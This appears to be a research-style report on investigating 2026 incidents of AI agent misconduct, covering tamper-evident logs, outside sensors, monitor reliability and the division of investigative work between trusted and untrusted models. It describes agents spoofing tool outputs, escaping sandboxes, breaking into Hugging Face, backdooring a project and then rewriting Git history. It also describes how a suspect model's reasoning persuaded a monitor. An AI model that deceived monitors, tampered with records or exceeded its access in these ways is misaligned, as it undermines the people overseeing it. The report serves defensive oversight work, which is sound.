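If the software copies the latest hash elsewhere once an hour, an intruder can rewrite up to an hour of records without leaving a trace.

### Keys that change

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (1997), gave a way to protect the entries made before an intruder arrived, even if the intruder takes over the logging machine and finds its secret key. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey developed a related design in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The basic procedure is as follows:

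1. Before logging starts, the logging machine and a separate, trusted machine share a secret key, K₀.
2. The logging machine uses its current key to calculate a tag for each entry. Nobody can produce a valid tag without the key.
3. At the end of each period, which may be a minute or a single entry, it calculates the next key from the current one with a function that is easy to run forwards and infeasible to reverse.
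4. It erases the old key.
5. To check the log, the trusted machine starts from K₀, recalculates every key in turn and tests every tag.

If Artifactory had kept a log like this, with a new key every minute, an agent that took over the logging machine at noon on 13 July would have found only the noon key. It could have forged entries from noon onwards, but could not have altered those from 8 to 12 July without detection. If the software had written a tag for every minute, even when nothing happened, investigators could also have detected a deleted minute.

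The protection depends on the old keys being gone, but backups of the logging machine could preserve them. Container resets would be a particular problem, because they would restore the old keys of a logger running inside the container.

### Merkle trees

Verifying one entry in a very long hash chain is slow because an investigator must recalculate every hash from that entry to the end. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For four entries, the software first hashes each one to get a, b, c and d. It then calculates p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, d), and finally the root, r = H(p, q). A change to any entry changes the root.

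To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the log's operator supplies the entry and two hashes, d and p. The investigator calculates c from the entry, q from c and d, and r from p and q, then compares r with a copy of the root obtained earlier. The investigator does not need to see the other three entries.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty-nine doublings make room for about 537 million entries, so proving that one transcript is among the 481 million that Anthropic searched would take about 29 hashes, or 928 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a plain chain, the investigator would need about 240 million hashes on average, or 7.7 gigabytes.

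Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach made a similar comparison in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). For a log of 80 million events, they put the proof from a hash chain at around 800 megabytes, while their tree-based prototype needed 3 kilobytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. Ten thousand agents each making one tool call every ten seconds would produce 1,000 events a second, so the computing power required is a weak reason to leave out tamper-evident logging.

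Their design can also show that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, with new entries only at the end. Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper specified in 2013, uses this method on the public web. Browsers rely on certificates to check that they have reached the genuine site, and the companies that issue certificates enter them in public logs. A site's owner can watch the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued. A log's operator could still show different versions to different people, so the people checking it need to compare the roots they receive.

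An AI laboratory could send the root of its transcript log to an outside organisation every day without revealing any transcripts. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave METR were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction but had no mathematical way to check. With a root from July, METR could have confirmed in August that each transcript was the one OpenAI had originally stored.

A tree would also help with legitimate redactions. If each tool call is a separate entry, the laboratory can withhold one and supply only its hash, so reviewers can see where something is missing and still verify the rest. The software should add random text to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise someone could identify a short entry by hashing likely guesses.

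### Keeping the recorder out of reach

None of these methods would have caught the SPOOFTEST entry, because tamper-evident logging only detects changes made after an entry is recorded. The logging software would have received the false output and added it to the chain with a valid hash. Every later check would have passed because nobody had changed the entry.

To find false entries, investigators need a second recorder that does not depend on the agent's environment. The server that runs the model can record each command the model requests. A sensor outside the sandbox can record which programs start, and the network gateway can record what data leaves. If the server recorded a request for one command but the sensor recorded a different program, investigators should look into the difference.

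The sensor has to be well outside the agent's sandbox. According to OpenAI, two research agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox on 9 July, ten days before agents took over the machine running an Artifactory container. A sensor on any of these machines would have been within the agents' reach. The sensor should therefore send a record of each event to another system immediately, so that an agent that later takes over the machine cannot retract it.

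The logging system also needs its own credentials, kept apart from shared stores like the one that agents read on 19 July. A recorder's credential should only allow it to add entries. An agent that stole the credential could then fill the log with junk, but could not change or delete existing entries. Write-once storage adds protection because it blocks all changes and deletions until a set date, even by an administrator. The people who administer the research cluster should not also administer this storage, because an agent that took over one of their accounts would then control both.

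OpenAI is putting more sensors on its machines and setting up consistent monitoring of accounts and networks across its research systems. It also says security controls should overlap and be independent of one another. These changes are sensible, but its published plan doesn't mention tamper-evident logs or write-once storage.

Laboratories also need to check separately whether the chain of thought has been altered and whether it is true. The model's server produces this text, so in the usual setup it never passes through the container where the commands run. An agent would therefore probably find it harder to alter than a tool's output. Even unaltered, the text may be false, because a model can write false reasoning in the first place.

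### Records the agents could not write

AISI discovered its incident on the morning of 28 July, when its network monitoring raised an alert about Tor traffic. An agent had been using Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code it had submitted. They declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

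The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, so some may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring detected the traffic after the fact and that it had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. It was also somewhat fortunate that the agent used Tor, because the same activity over an ordinary web connection, which the test allowed, might not have triggered an alert.

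The network record was valuable because the agent could create traffic but had no known way to edit the record. AISI found no attempt by any agent to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. But the alert showed only that data was leaving by an unusual route, so staff needed the transcript and GitHub's public pages to find out what the agent was doing.

Some outside records are less secure than they look. When someone publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) adds that it rewrote Git history. Git, which tracks changes to a project's code, works much like a hash chain, because the identifier of each saved change is a hash that covers the change before it. Anyone with an older copy can see that the identifiers have changed, but someone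 who first looks after the rewrite will find a consistent history with nothing obviously wrong.

Investigators should therefore ask GitHub for its server records and ask maintainers for any copies they downloaded. Old notification emails are also useful, because editing a comment does not change the emails GitHub has already sent.

The OpenAI investigation depended on the match, described earlier, between its records and Hugging Face's. The matching credentials are the weakest evidence. They belonged to Hugging Face users, and the agents had found them on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. OpenAI concluded from this match only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The outside storage account is better evidence, though its owner's credentials had also leaked. The name of OpenAI's Artifactory server is the most persuasive, because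 an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use an internal OpenAI server. Hugging Face had disclosed its break-in before OpenAI suspected its own agents, so OpenAI's theory could not have shaped Hugging Face's original findings. But the account of the match comes from OpenAI, and Hugging Face's own logs would be better evidence.

Agents gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines, so investigators should consider that the agents may have tampered with any logs stored only on that machine.

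The transcripts also match Hugging Face's account of how the attack ended. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and METR found agents remarking in the transcripts that day that their credentials had stopped working. The agents had no obvious reason to invent that. To test its reconstructed timeline, METR also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. METR's times were right to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen a clock, and to within a few minutes for the ten where METR had estimated the time from nearby actions.

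Even a record that agents could write to can help confirm that a command ran. In its final test for missing transcripts, METR traced most of the sampled messages to the tool calls that wrote them. Those commands must have had the effect the transcripts show, because the messages turned up on a different system. One of the agents tested a spoof in a similar way, by entering a command that should have created a file and then checking for the file, which did not exist. An investigator with a copy of the container could make the same check for any command that should have left something behind.

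The names on the message board were weaker evidence, because any agent could post under any name. Early on 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action the other had not wanted. The agents responded by signing some messages. An agent kept a secret key and published a matching public key, which other agents could use to check that the holder of the secret key had written a message. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

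A signature could show that two messages came from the same key, but nothing showed that the key belonged to the agent named on the messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The 429 messages made up less than 1 per cent of the roughly 63,000 on the board. METR became confident that each name usually referred to the same agent only after it had enough transcripts to trace the messages back.

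### Grading each claim

Investigators can turn all this into a routine check on every factual claim they intend to publish:

1. Write the claim as one event, with the agent, the action, the time and the effect. "The agent attacked the company" covers too many events to check at once.
2. List every record that supports or contradicts it.
3. For each record, work out which agents could have written to it or changed it, either at the time or before investigators collected it. If agents were cooperating, this includes what their partners could reach.
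4. Group records that have a common source. A transcript, a model's summary of it and a chart made from the summary count as one record.
5. Count the remaining groups that lay outside the agents' reach, and put that number beside the claim. If any record contradicts the claim, say so and resolve the conflict before using the number.

The fourth step prevents the most tempting mistake, which is counting records as independent when they share a source. Suppose that when a claim is false, a record still has a one in 20 chance of supporting it. Two independent records would both support the false claim only once in 400 times, but two copies of the same record would do so once in 20 times, as often as a single record. For the same reason, 1,300 transcripts from one recorder are not 1,300 independent checks on whether the recorder worked.

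Applied to four claims from the 2026 incidents, the procedure gives these results:

| Claim | Records outside the agents' reach | Count |
|---|---|---:|
| An agent in AISI's test was acting on the live internet | AISI's network monitoring and GitHub's server records | 2 |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's investigation | 1 |
| An agent ran a particular command inside its own container | None, unless an outside sensor recorded it | 0 |
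| No agent deleted messages from the board | None | 0 |

The count roughly indicates how much checking a claim has had, but investigators still have to judge the quality of each record. The second claim has a count of only one because the agents could write to the board, the storage account and parts of their own transcripts. It is still very well supported, since Hugging Face's findings matched OpenAI's in several specific details and OpenAI accepts that its agents were responsible.

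METR thinks agents are unlikely to have materially altered the board, partly because they had little reason to. However, it had no earlier copy to compare with the one from 20 July.

Claims with a count of zero can still go into a report, because most of what agents do inside a container leaves no other record. Investigators should word them as statements about what the transcript records. "The transcript records that the agent deleted the file" is accurate even if the entry is false. To write "the agent deleted the file", investigators need a second record, such as a copy of the disc without the file on it.

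## How relatedness and persuasion distort a model's reading

A complete and accurate transcript can still mislead the model that reads it. In Anthropic's PyPI incident, the misleading part was Mythos 5's commentary on its own actions. No hash or outside sensor would have caught this, because Mythos 5 did write those words.

### A monitor that accepted the suspect's story

Anthropic tried its offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, on three of its incidents. The monitor's first stage is Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions on what to look for, and the second is a filter. Anthropic built it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage but also expects it to catch unusually reckless actions.

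The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack, and it flagged about 1 per cent of the actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

The same monitor read the same actions both times, so the reasoning almost certainly caused the difference. But the comparison used a single transcript, and Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms. Without seeing the reasoning, the monitor might also flag half the actions in a legitimate hacking exercise. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compared many monitor models and found that models that miss less misbehaviour tend to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54).

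An investigator who always deleted the reasoning would have caught Mythos 5's incident but probably missed the internal research model's. The monitor would have caught the research model, but probably only because the model wrote in its reasoning about the harm it was doing. The monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results, and Anthropic suggests that it may be hard to tell from the transcript alone that the model had harmed anyone. A different classifier, which checks each action in Claude Code before it runs, would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 per cent of the research model's, perhaps because the research model's actions looked like ordinary moves in a capture-the-flag exercise.

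Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced the same kind of persuasion on purpose. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to prefer certain answers, such as recommending a later reward over an immediate one, and gave it written rules that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the rules more often and wrote increasingly strained arguments that it was following them. One model wrote that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to fight racism.

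The original Llama 3 8B then acted as the monitor, judging each answer once alone and once with the reasoning. The longer the other model had trained, the more of its answers the monitor correctly rejected without the reasoning but accepted with it. When Howe and Carroll used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable model from Google, this happened with at most two of 60 answers.

The stronger monitor also came from another developer, whereas the one it replaced was a close relative of the suspect, so the experiment can't show whether capability or relatedness made the difference. Mythos 5's reasoning still persuaded Opus 4.8, which is far more capable than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Perhaps capability protects a monitor only when the monitor is much more capable than the model it is reading.

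### Fresh copies of the suspect

The fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the PyPI tool outputs one at a time judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5's chain of thought had clearly labelled only 1 per cent as real. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27 per cent. (The 1 per cent represents three cases, so Anthropic must have counted roughly 300 actions and not all 1,881.)

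The gap between 79 and 1 exaggerates the effect of context, because Anthropic asked the fresh copies a direct question, while the suspect had to raise it unprompted. The research model offers a fairer comparison, because Anthropic looked only at the period when that model was already running its own tests of whether the internet was real. Fresh copies judged 66 per cent of the evidence to be real, against 31 per cent in the original reasoning. This gap is still large, but less than half the size of the first.

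Asking Mythos 5 directly did not fix the problem either. Anthropic questioned copies stopped at different points in the run. Shortly after the decision to upload the package, about 88 per cent of answers acknowledged possible real-world effects. By action 250, long before the first compaction, only about 15 per cent did.

Anthropic does not report how often fresh copies would call an output real when it came from a genuine simulation. That control would be useful because a model that called everything real would have scored higher than 79 per cent.

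Even so, the same model interpreted the same evidence very differently depending on what came before it, so relatedness alone cannot explain the error. A copy of the suspect might read the evidence quite well in small pieces, and a model from another developer might read it badly after hundreds of pages of the suspect's commentary. Small pieces suit narrow questions, such as who owns a particular server, but an investigator needs a longer stretch to see what the agent was trying to do.

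Models from the same company also differ widely. Anthropic placed the incident transcripts in the histories of nine Claude models and asked each whether the reasoning so far had been biased. On its own transcript, Mythos 5 admitted bias about 23 per cent of the time. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so nearly every time on all three transcripts. When Anthropic asked whether the systems in the Mythos 5 and research model transcripts were real, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were the least likely to say yes. The offline monitor used Opus 4.8, so it may have failed partly because of a weakness specific to that model.

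### Judging its own turn

Anthropic's comparison presented the transcript to each model as the model's own past behaviour, and this framing can change the verdict. A chat model's input is a series of turns, some from the user and some from the model itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge an action differently when it appears in their own turn.

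Models judged their own actions too leniently, and the bias was strongest when the model had actually just produced the action. In one test, models rated code patches they had written. In a fresh conversation, they rated a working patch above a broken one 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 92 per cent when the model rated the patch in its next turn, and to 89 per cent when it did so in the same reply. The models mostly inflated their ratings of broken patches, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak was in its own turn. Giving a model more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

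Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed the score by less than half a point out of ten. So the investigator can have the same weights as the agent under investigation without triggering much of this particular bias, provided it reads the transcript in a new conversation as material supplied by the user. Continuing the agent's own session and asking it to assess itself would produce much more bias. However, the tests used short, simple tasks, and nobody knows how large the effect would be after a thirty-hour run.

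### Do models favour their own writing?

Most of the evidence on leniency towards familiar text comes from research on model judges, which score other models' answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provided much of the early evidence for this leniency. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, then choose between summaries without being told who wrote them. All three models favoured their own. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time. When GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were trained to recognise their own writing better, both models favoured it more.

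But a model might prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the preference in capable models was justified. Harmful preference appeared mainly on questions the judge had answered wrongly.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, then asked whether even this harmful part was related to authorship. A judge that cannot solve a problem is likely to be bad at grading answers to it. They therefore took questions that a judge had got wrong and measured how often it preferred its wrong answer to a better one. Then they replaced its wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured again. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference.

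On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers 62 per cent of the time. It would have favoured other models' wrong answers about 43 per cent of the time, which leaves 19 points of real self-preference. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same test, almost no self-preference remained. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the measured bias exceeded the control. On the same two news collections used by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no excess preference for their own inferior summaries and, if anything, preferred other models' inferior summaries more.

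A lenient verdict may have a cause other than the investigator model's relatedness to the suspect. The investigator might excuse a network attack because it doesn't understand the attack, and a model from another company that also didn't understand it would excuse it too.

Some self-preference persists even with good controls. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared each judge with a panel of outside judges scoring the same answer. The judges favoured their own answers even when authorship was hidden, and revealing who wrote them reduced the bias by only about 8 per cent. Deleting the suspect's name from a transcript, though easy, is therefore unlikely to help much.

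### Family, capability or writing style

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives the best measurement of judges' preference for text from their own model family. The study used four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), and no judge scored its own text. Judges from every family compared the same pairs of answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

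Awuni and colleagues measured bias by comparing how different judges rated the same answers. Qwen judges gave Qwen answers 62.0 per cent support, and the other judges gave them 54.4 per cent on average, a difference of 7.6 points. All four families favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Checking only whether a Qwen judge prefers Qwen answers to the rest would have overstated the bias at 16 points, because Qwen's answers were the best in the group and a fair judge would prefer them too. The same check would have shown no bias for Yi, whose answers were the weakest.

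The judges' preference for text from their own family was linked much more closely to how predictable the text was to them than to its broad writing style. On average, a judge gave each token about twice the probability when the text came from its own family, and accounting for this removed 61 per cent of the family effect. A standard measure of how similar two texts are in meaning and style had no predictive value, although it would have missed details such as frequent lists or hedging. The study doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference, but it adds to the concern about investigators trained on the outputs of the model under investigation.

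The effect does not appear in every task. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a small Qwen model wrote accounts that judges assessed against known answers. A larger Qwen judge scored 0.605 on one test, slightly below the 0.615 of a judge from another developer, DeepSeek. A judge with the same weights as the writer never gained more than the DeepSeek judge. Preferences may matter less when the judge has a definite question to answer, which is one reason to ask investigator models about specific events rather than how reasonable the agent was.

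Two models can also make the same mistakes without either favouring the other's text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

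On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. Capability also mattered, and it mattered more on Helm, where sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Two models on Helm that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) links shared mistakes to lenient judging. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a Qwen2.5-72B judge marked 71 per cent of answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice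 version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. Among 130 models, mistakes also became more alike as accuracy rose, including between models from different developers.

Family has a real but modest effect in these studies, and the capabilities of the investigating model and the suspect can matter more. A weak investigating model may not understand the attack or may be persuaded by the suspect's arguments, but a strong one is more likely to share a strong suspect's mistakes. These experiments mostly used exam questions and models from 2024 or earlier, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size in a modern investigation.

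### What a second reader adds

Investigators often give a transcript to two models in the hope that one will catch what the other misses. How well this works depends on whether they miss the same things. If each reader misses a share p of harmful transcripts, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two readers each miss 10 per cent of harmful transcripts. If their misses are independent, both readers miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of the transcripts. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5 percentage points, to 5.5 per cent. Out of 1,000 harmful transcripts, both readers would miss 55 instead of 10.

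*SynthAVE* (2026), a project that uses models to label products for online shops, measured such correlations among 21 judges, some of which differed only in their prompts. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The table applies these figures to readers who each miss 10 per cent.

| Pair of readers | Correlation | Missed by both | Missed out of 1,000 |
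|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| Different families, as in *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 4.1% | 41 |
| Same family, as in *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 5.8% | 58 |
| Always miss the same transcripts | 1 | 10.0% | 100 |

Using a second model family would catch 17 more incidents per thousand than using the same family twice, which is worthwhile, but it would still miss four times as many as independent readers would. Labelling products is very different from investigating a cyberattack, so investigators would need to measure the correlation on their own material.

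Adding more readers brings surprisingly little. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would be worth as much is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among its nine judges, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. With that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges.

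*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.206, among ten open models, so together they were worth 3.5 independent judges. Differences in family, prompt style or training seed did not simply explain the shared errors. One of the paper's datasets showed a clear family effect, but the ten models were still worth only 3.4 independent judges on it.

Software engineers have run into the same problem. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and take a majority vote, on the assumption that the versions will fail at different times. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each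 program on a million test inputs. The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than we would expect if they failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

Different programmers made mistakes on the same unusual cases because parts of the problem were hard, not because they had copied one another. Some passages in an agent transcript will also be hard, and models from different companies will misread the same ones.

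Unlike Knight and Leveson's specification, a transcript also contains an argument for the wrong answer. Two investigator models that both read the suspect's reasoning are exposed to the same argument. Changing the model family may not help much, but giving one investigator a copy of the transcript without the reasoning removes its exposure to the argument.

### Reading the actions first

The monitor test suggests reading each important transcript twice, first without the reasoning and then with it. A workable procedure is as follows:

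1. Make two copies of the transcript. The first contains the agent's instructions, its tool calls and the results. The second is complete. Summaries from context compaction belong only in the second copy, because the suspect may have written its interpretation into them.
2. Give the reader the facts it needs to recognise harm, such as which systems were in scope and who owns the addresses the agent contacted.
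3. Start a new conversation, put the first copy in the user's turn, and ask specific questions. What did the agent access or change? Who owned it? Did the instructions allow it? The reader should cite the entry behind each answer.
4. Save the verdict before anyone shows that reader the reasoning.
5. Give the complete transcript to another fresh copy of the reader, without the first verdict, and ask the same questions. Also ask it to list any claim in the reasoning that affects its answer, together with the tool output that supports the claim.
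6. Keep both verdicts and send disagreements for checking.

The second step matters because none of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents specified which systems were in scope, so a monitor reading the research model's actions had no list to compare them with. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises outside evaluators to give their monitors the scope of each exercise. It also recommends monitoring the model's thinking, actions and network activity, but does not suggest reading the actions separately first. The Mythos 5 result is a good reason to add that advice.

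Using a fresh copy in the fifth step avoids the bias that Khullar and colleagues found. If the reader continued in the same conversation, its first verdict would appear in its own earlier turn, and it might defend that verdict.

Disagreements between the two readings are informative:

| Actions only | With reasoning | What investigators should consider |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | The harm is visible in the actions, and the reasoning did not excuse it |
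| Harmful | Harmless | The suspect may have persuaded the reader, as Mythos 5 did, or may have given a true and innocent explanation |
| Harmless | Harmful | The reasoning may reveal harm that the actions do not show, as with the research model |
| Harmless | Harmless | Nothing harmful happened, or both readings missed it |

Spoofed tool calls are another reason to keep the second reading. The actions-only copy could contain a command that never ran, and the agents in the OpenAI case often revealed their spoofing in their reasoning.

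In the second row, a verdict should change only if something outside the suspect's commentary supports the innocent explanation. Mythos 5's claim that PyPI was simulated would have failed this test, since the tool outputs mostly suggested that it was real. An agent's claim that its operator had authorised an action might pass if the authorisation appears in the instructions.

Removing the chain of thought leaves some of the suspect's persuasive writing in place, because tool calls also contain the agent's code comments, notes to itself and messages to other agents. For example, the "temporary network diagnostics" label from the OpenAI case would remain in an actions-only copy. Investigators could also strip comments, but a false comment may be evidence of deception. It is probably better to keep the comments and tell the investigating model to treat any description the agent wrote as a claim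 to check.

The procedure roughly doubles the compute needed for reading and adds false alarms. If each reading wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless transcripts, two readings of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic reviewed would produce between 92,000 and 184,000 false alarms, depending on how often both readings flagged the same transcript. Asking for citations could make this worse. *AutoMonitor-Bench* found that when monitors had to provide evidence, they missed fewer safety and permission violations but raised many more false alarms. Two full readings therefore make most sense for transcripts already picked out by a search that uses less compute.

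Some of the text in a transcript may also act as instructions to the investigator. The message board in the OpenAI case was full of assignments for whichever agent read them, and an investigator model with tools is also an agent. To obtain insecure code for their tests, Khullar and colleagues planted comments from a supposed maintainer in the files, and models followed them. An investigator reading such a file could make the same mistake.

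Investigators should therefore mark where the transcript begins and ends, and tell the model reading it to treat everything inside as evidence and not to follow any instructions there. Models sometimes follow such instructions anyway, so the model should also have no tools that could send messages, run the agent's code or change the evidence. If it finds a passage that tells reviewers what to conclude, it should report the passage as a finding, since an attempt to influence reviewers is relevant to the investigation.

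## Deciding which model does which part of the investigation

Reading the actions first helps a model that is trying to investigate properly, but does little to stop one that is trying to protect the suspect agents. Investigators therefore also have to decide how much of the work to give to a model that might be dishonest.

One way to think about this choice is to divide models into trusted and untrusted, as Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues did in *AI Control* (2023). Users are willing to assume that a trusted model is not deceiving them, usually because it is too weak to do so well. An untrusted model is capable enough that nobody can rule out deception, even if it has never been caught lying. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4 was the untrusted model and wrote code that might contain a hidden backdoor. The weaker GPT-3.5 and a small amount of human checking had to catch any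 backdoor.

A trusted model may make many mistakes, but they are unlikely to be part of a plan. Trust doesn't depend on how closely a model is related to the one under investigation, so an old, weak model from the same family may be trusted while a rival company's newest model is not. Because trust is only an assumption, investigators should write down which models they trust and why.

### Dividing the work

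The safest division of labour depends on how easily people could discover that a model had got something wrong.

| Task | What a mistaken or dishonest model could do | How it would show | Which model may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering transcripts for closer review | Drop the ones that matter | It may never show unless investigators test the filter on known cases or read some of the rejects | Keyword rules and a trusted model. An untrusted model may add transcripts but not remove any |
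| Extracting facts, such as times, commands and quotations | Invent an entry or leave one out | A text search exposes an invented quotation, and a second model's list may expose an omission | Any model, if it gives the transcript and entry number for every fact |
| Summarising | Repeat the suspect's account, or write true sentences that give a false impression | Only a comparison with the original shows it | An untrusted model, but only to help people find their way around the records |
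| Judging severity | Rate a serious act as minor | Another model disagrees, or the rating does not fit a written scale | Two models from different developers, with the higher rating standing until a person has looked |
| Writing conclusions | Leave out contrary evidence or choose the kinder explanation | Readers may never notice | People. A model may look for claims that lack a supporting record |

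Filtering needs the most care, because people never see what the filter removes. Suppose 50 of 10,000 transcripts contain something harmful, and two models that check them make independent mistakes. The trusted model catches 70 per cent of the harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The untrusted model, if it is honest, catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 1 per cent.

If the untrusted model screens whatever the trusted model has flagged, reviewers receive about 32 of the 50 harmful transcripts and only five false alarms. That leaves them very little to read, but a dishonest untrusted model could reduce the 32 to zero. If reviewers instead receive everything that either model flagged, they get 48 or 49 of the 50, and a dishonest model cannot push the number below 35. However, they also get about 590 false alarms. A dishonest model could also flag thousands of harmless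 transcripts to overwhelm the reviewers, but they would notice that. In practice, models often miss the same transcripts, so the two together would catch fewer than 48.

A dishonest model has the least opportunity to mislead investigators when its task is extraction and it has to cite its sources. A program can check in seconds whether a quotation appears in the cited transcript entry. Investigators should reread the original passages before they publish anything that depends on a summary, because no program can check whether a summary is fair.

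### The four candidates

Most investigators will be choosing between four kinds of model:

| Candidate | Capability | Independence from the suspect | Confidentiality | Cost | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model of the suspect's family | Highest | Lowest | Records stay with the developer | High | The developer can switch off its filters |
| Older, weaker relative | Lower | Low, but the model is less able to deceive | Records stay with the developer | Low | The developer can switch off its filters |
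| Another developer's hosted model | High | Higher | Records go to another company | High | Likely, unless that company makes an exception |
| Open-weight model run in-house | Often somewhat lower | High, unless the suspect uses the same model | Records stay in-house | Hardware and staff | No provider can block a request, though the model itself may decline |

An older related model is easier to trust because it is weaker, but the agent under investigation may also be able to persuade it more easily. Opus 4.8, which is older than Mythos 5, accepted Mythos 5's claim that the internet was simulated. A weak related model is probably better suited to answering narrow questions about what the agent did than to judging whether the agent's excuse is valid.

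Sending incident transcripts to another developer would expose raw chains of thought, which laboratories guard closely, and possibly working credentials and details of unpatched vulnerabilities. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty raw snippets, to protect its intellectual property, so it would have been reluctant to send 1,300 complete transcripts to Anthropic or Google.

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so investigators can keep a copy of the exact model they used and repeat the analysis years later. A provider may change or withdraw a hosted model. Open-weight models can also be close to hosted ones in capability. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K3 in July, developers in a blind test of web design code preferred it to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to the technology news site The Stack. However, web design is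 very different from forensics, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, more than most companies have available.

Prices also vary widely within a single model family. In June the software developer Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's prices per million input tokens as $5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.50 for the smaller Terra and $1 for Luna, the smallest. If METR's 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, reading them all once would cost $32,500 with Sol and $6,500 with Luna, excluding output.

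Investigators could also save money by asking all their questions about one transcript before moving on to the next. Asking twelve separate questions of every transcript would cost $390,000 with Sol at full price. OpenAI charges 25 per cent extra to store a text temporarily, then takes 90 per cent off each later reading, so asking the questions in this order would cut the total to about $76,000. Each question could still go to a fresh copy of the model.

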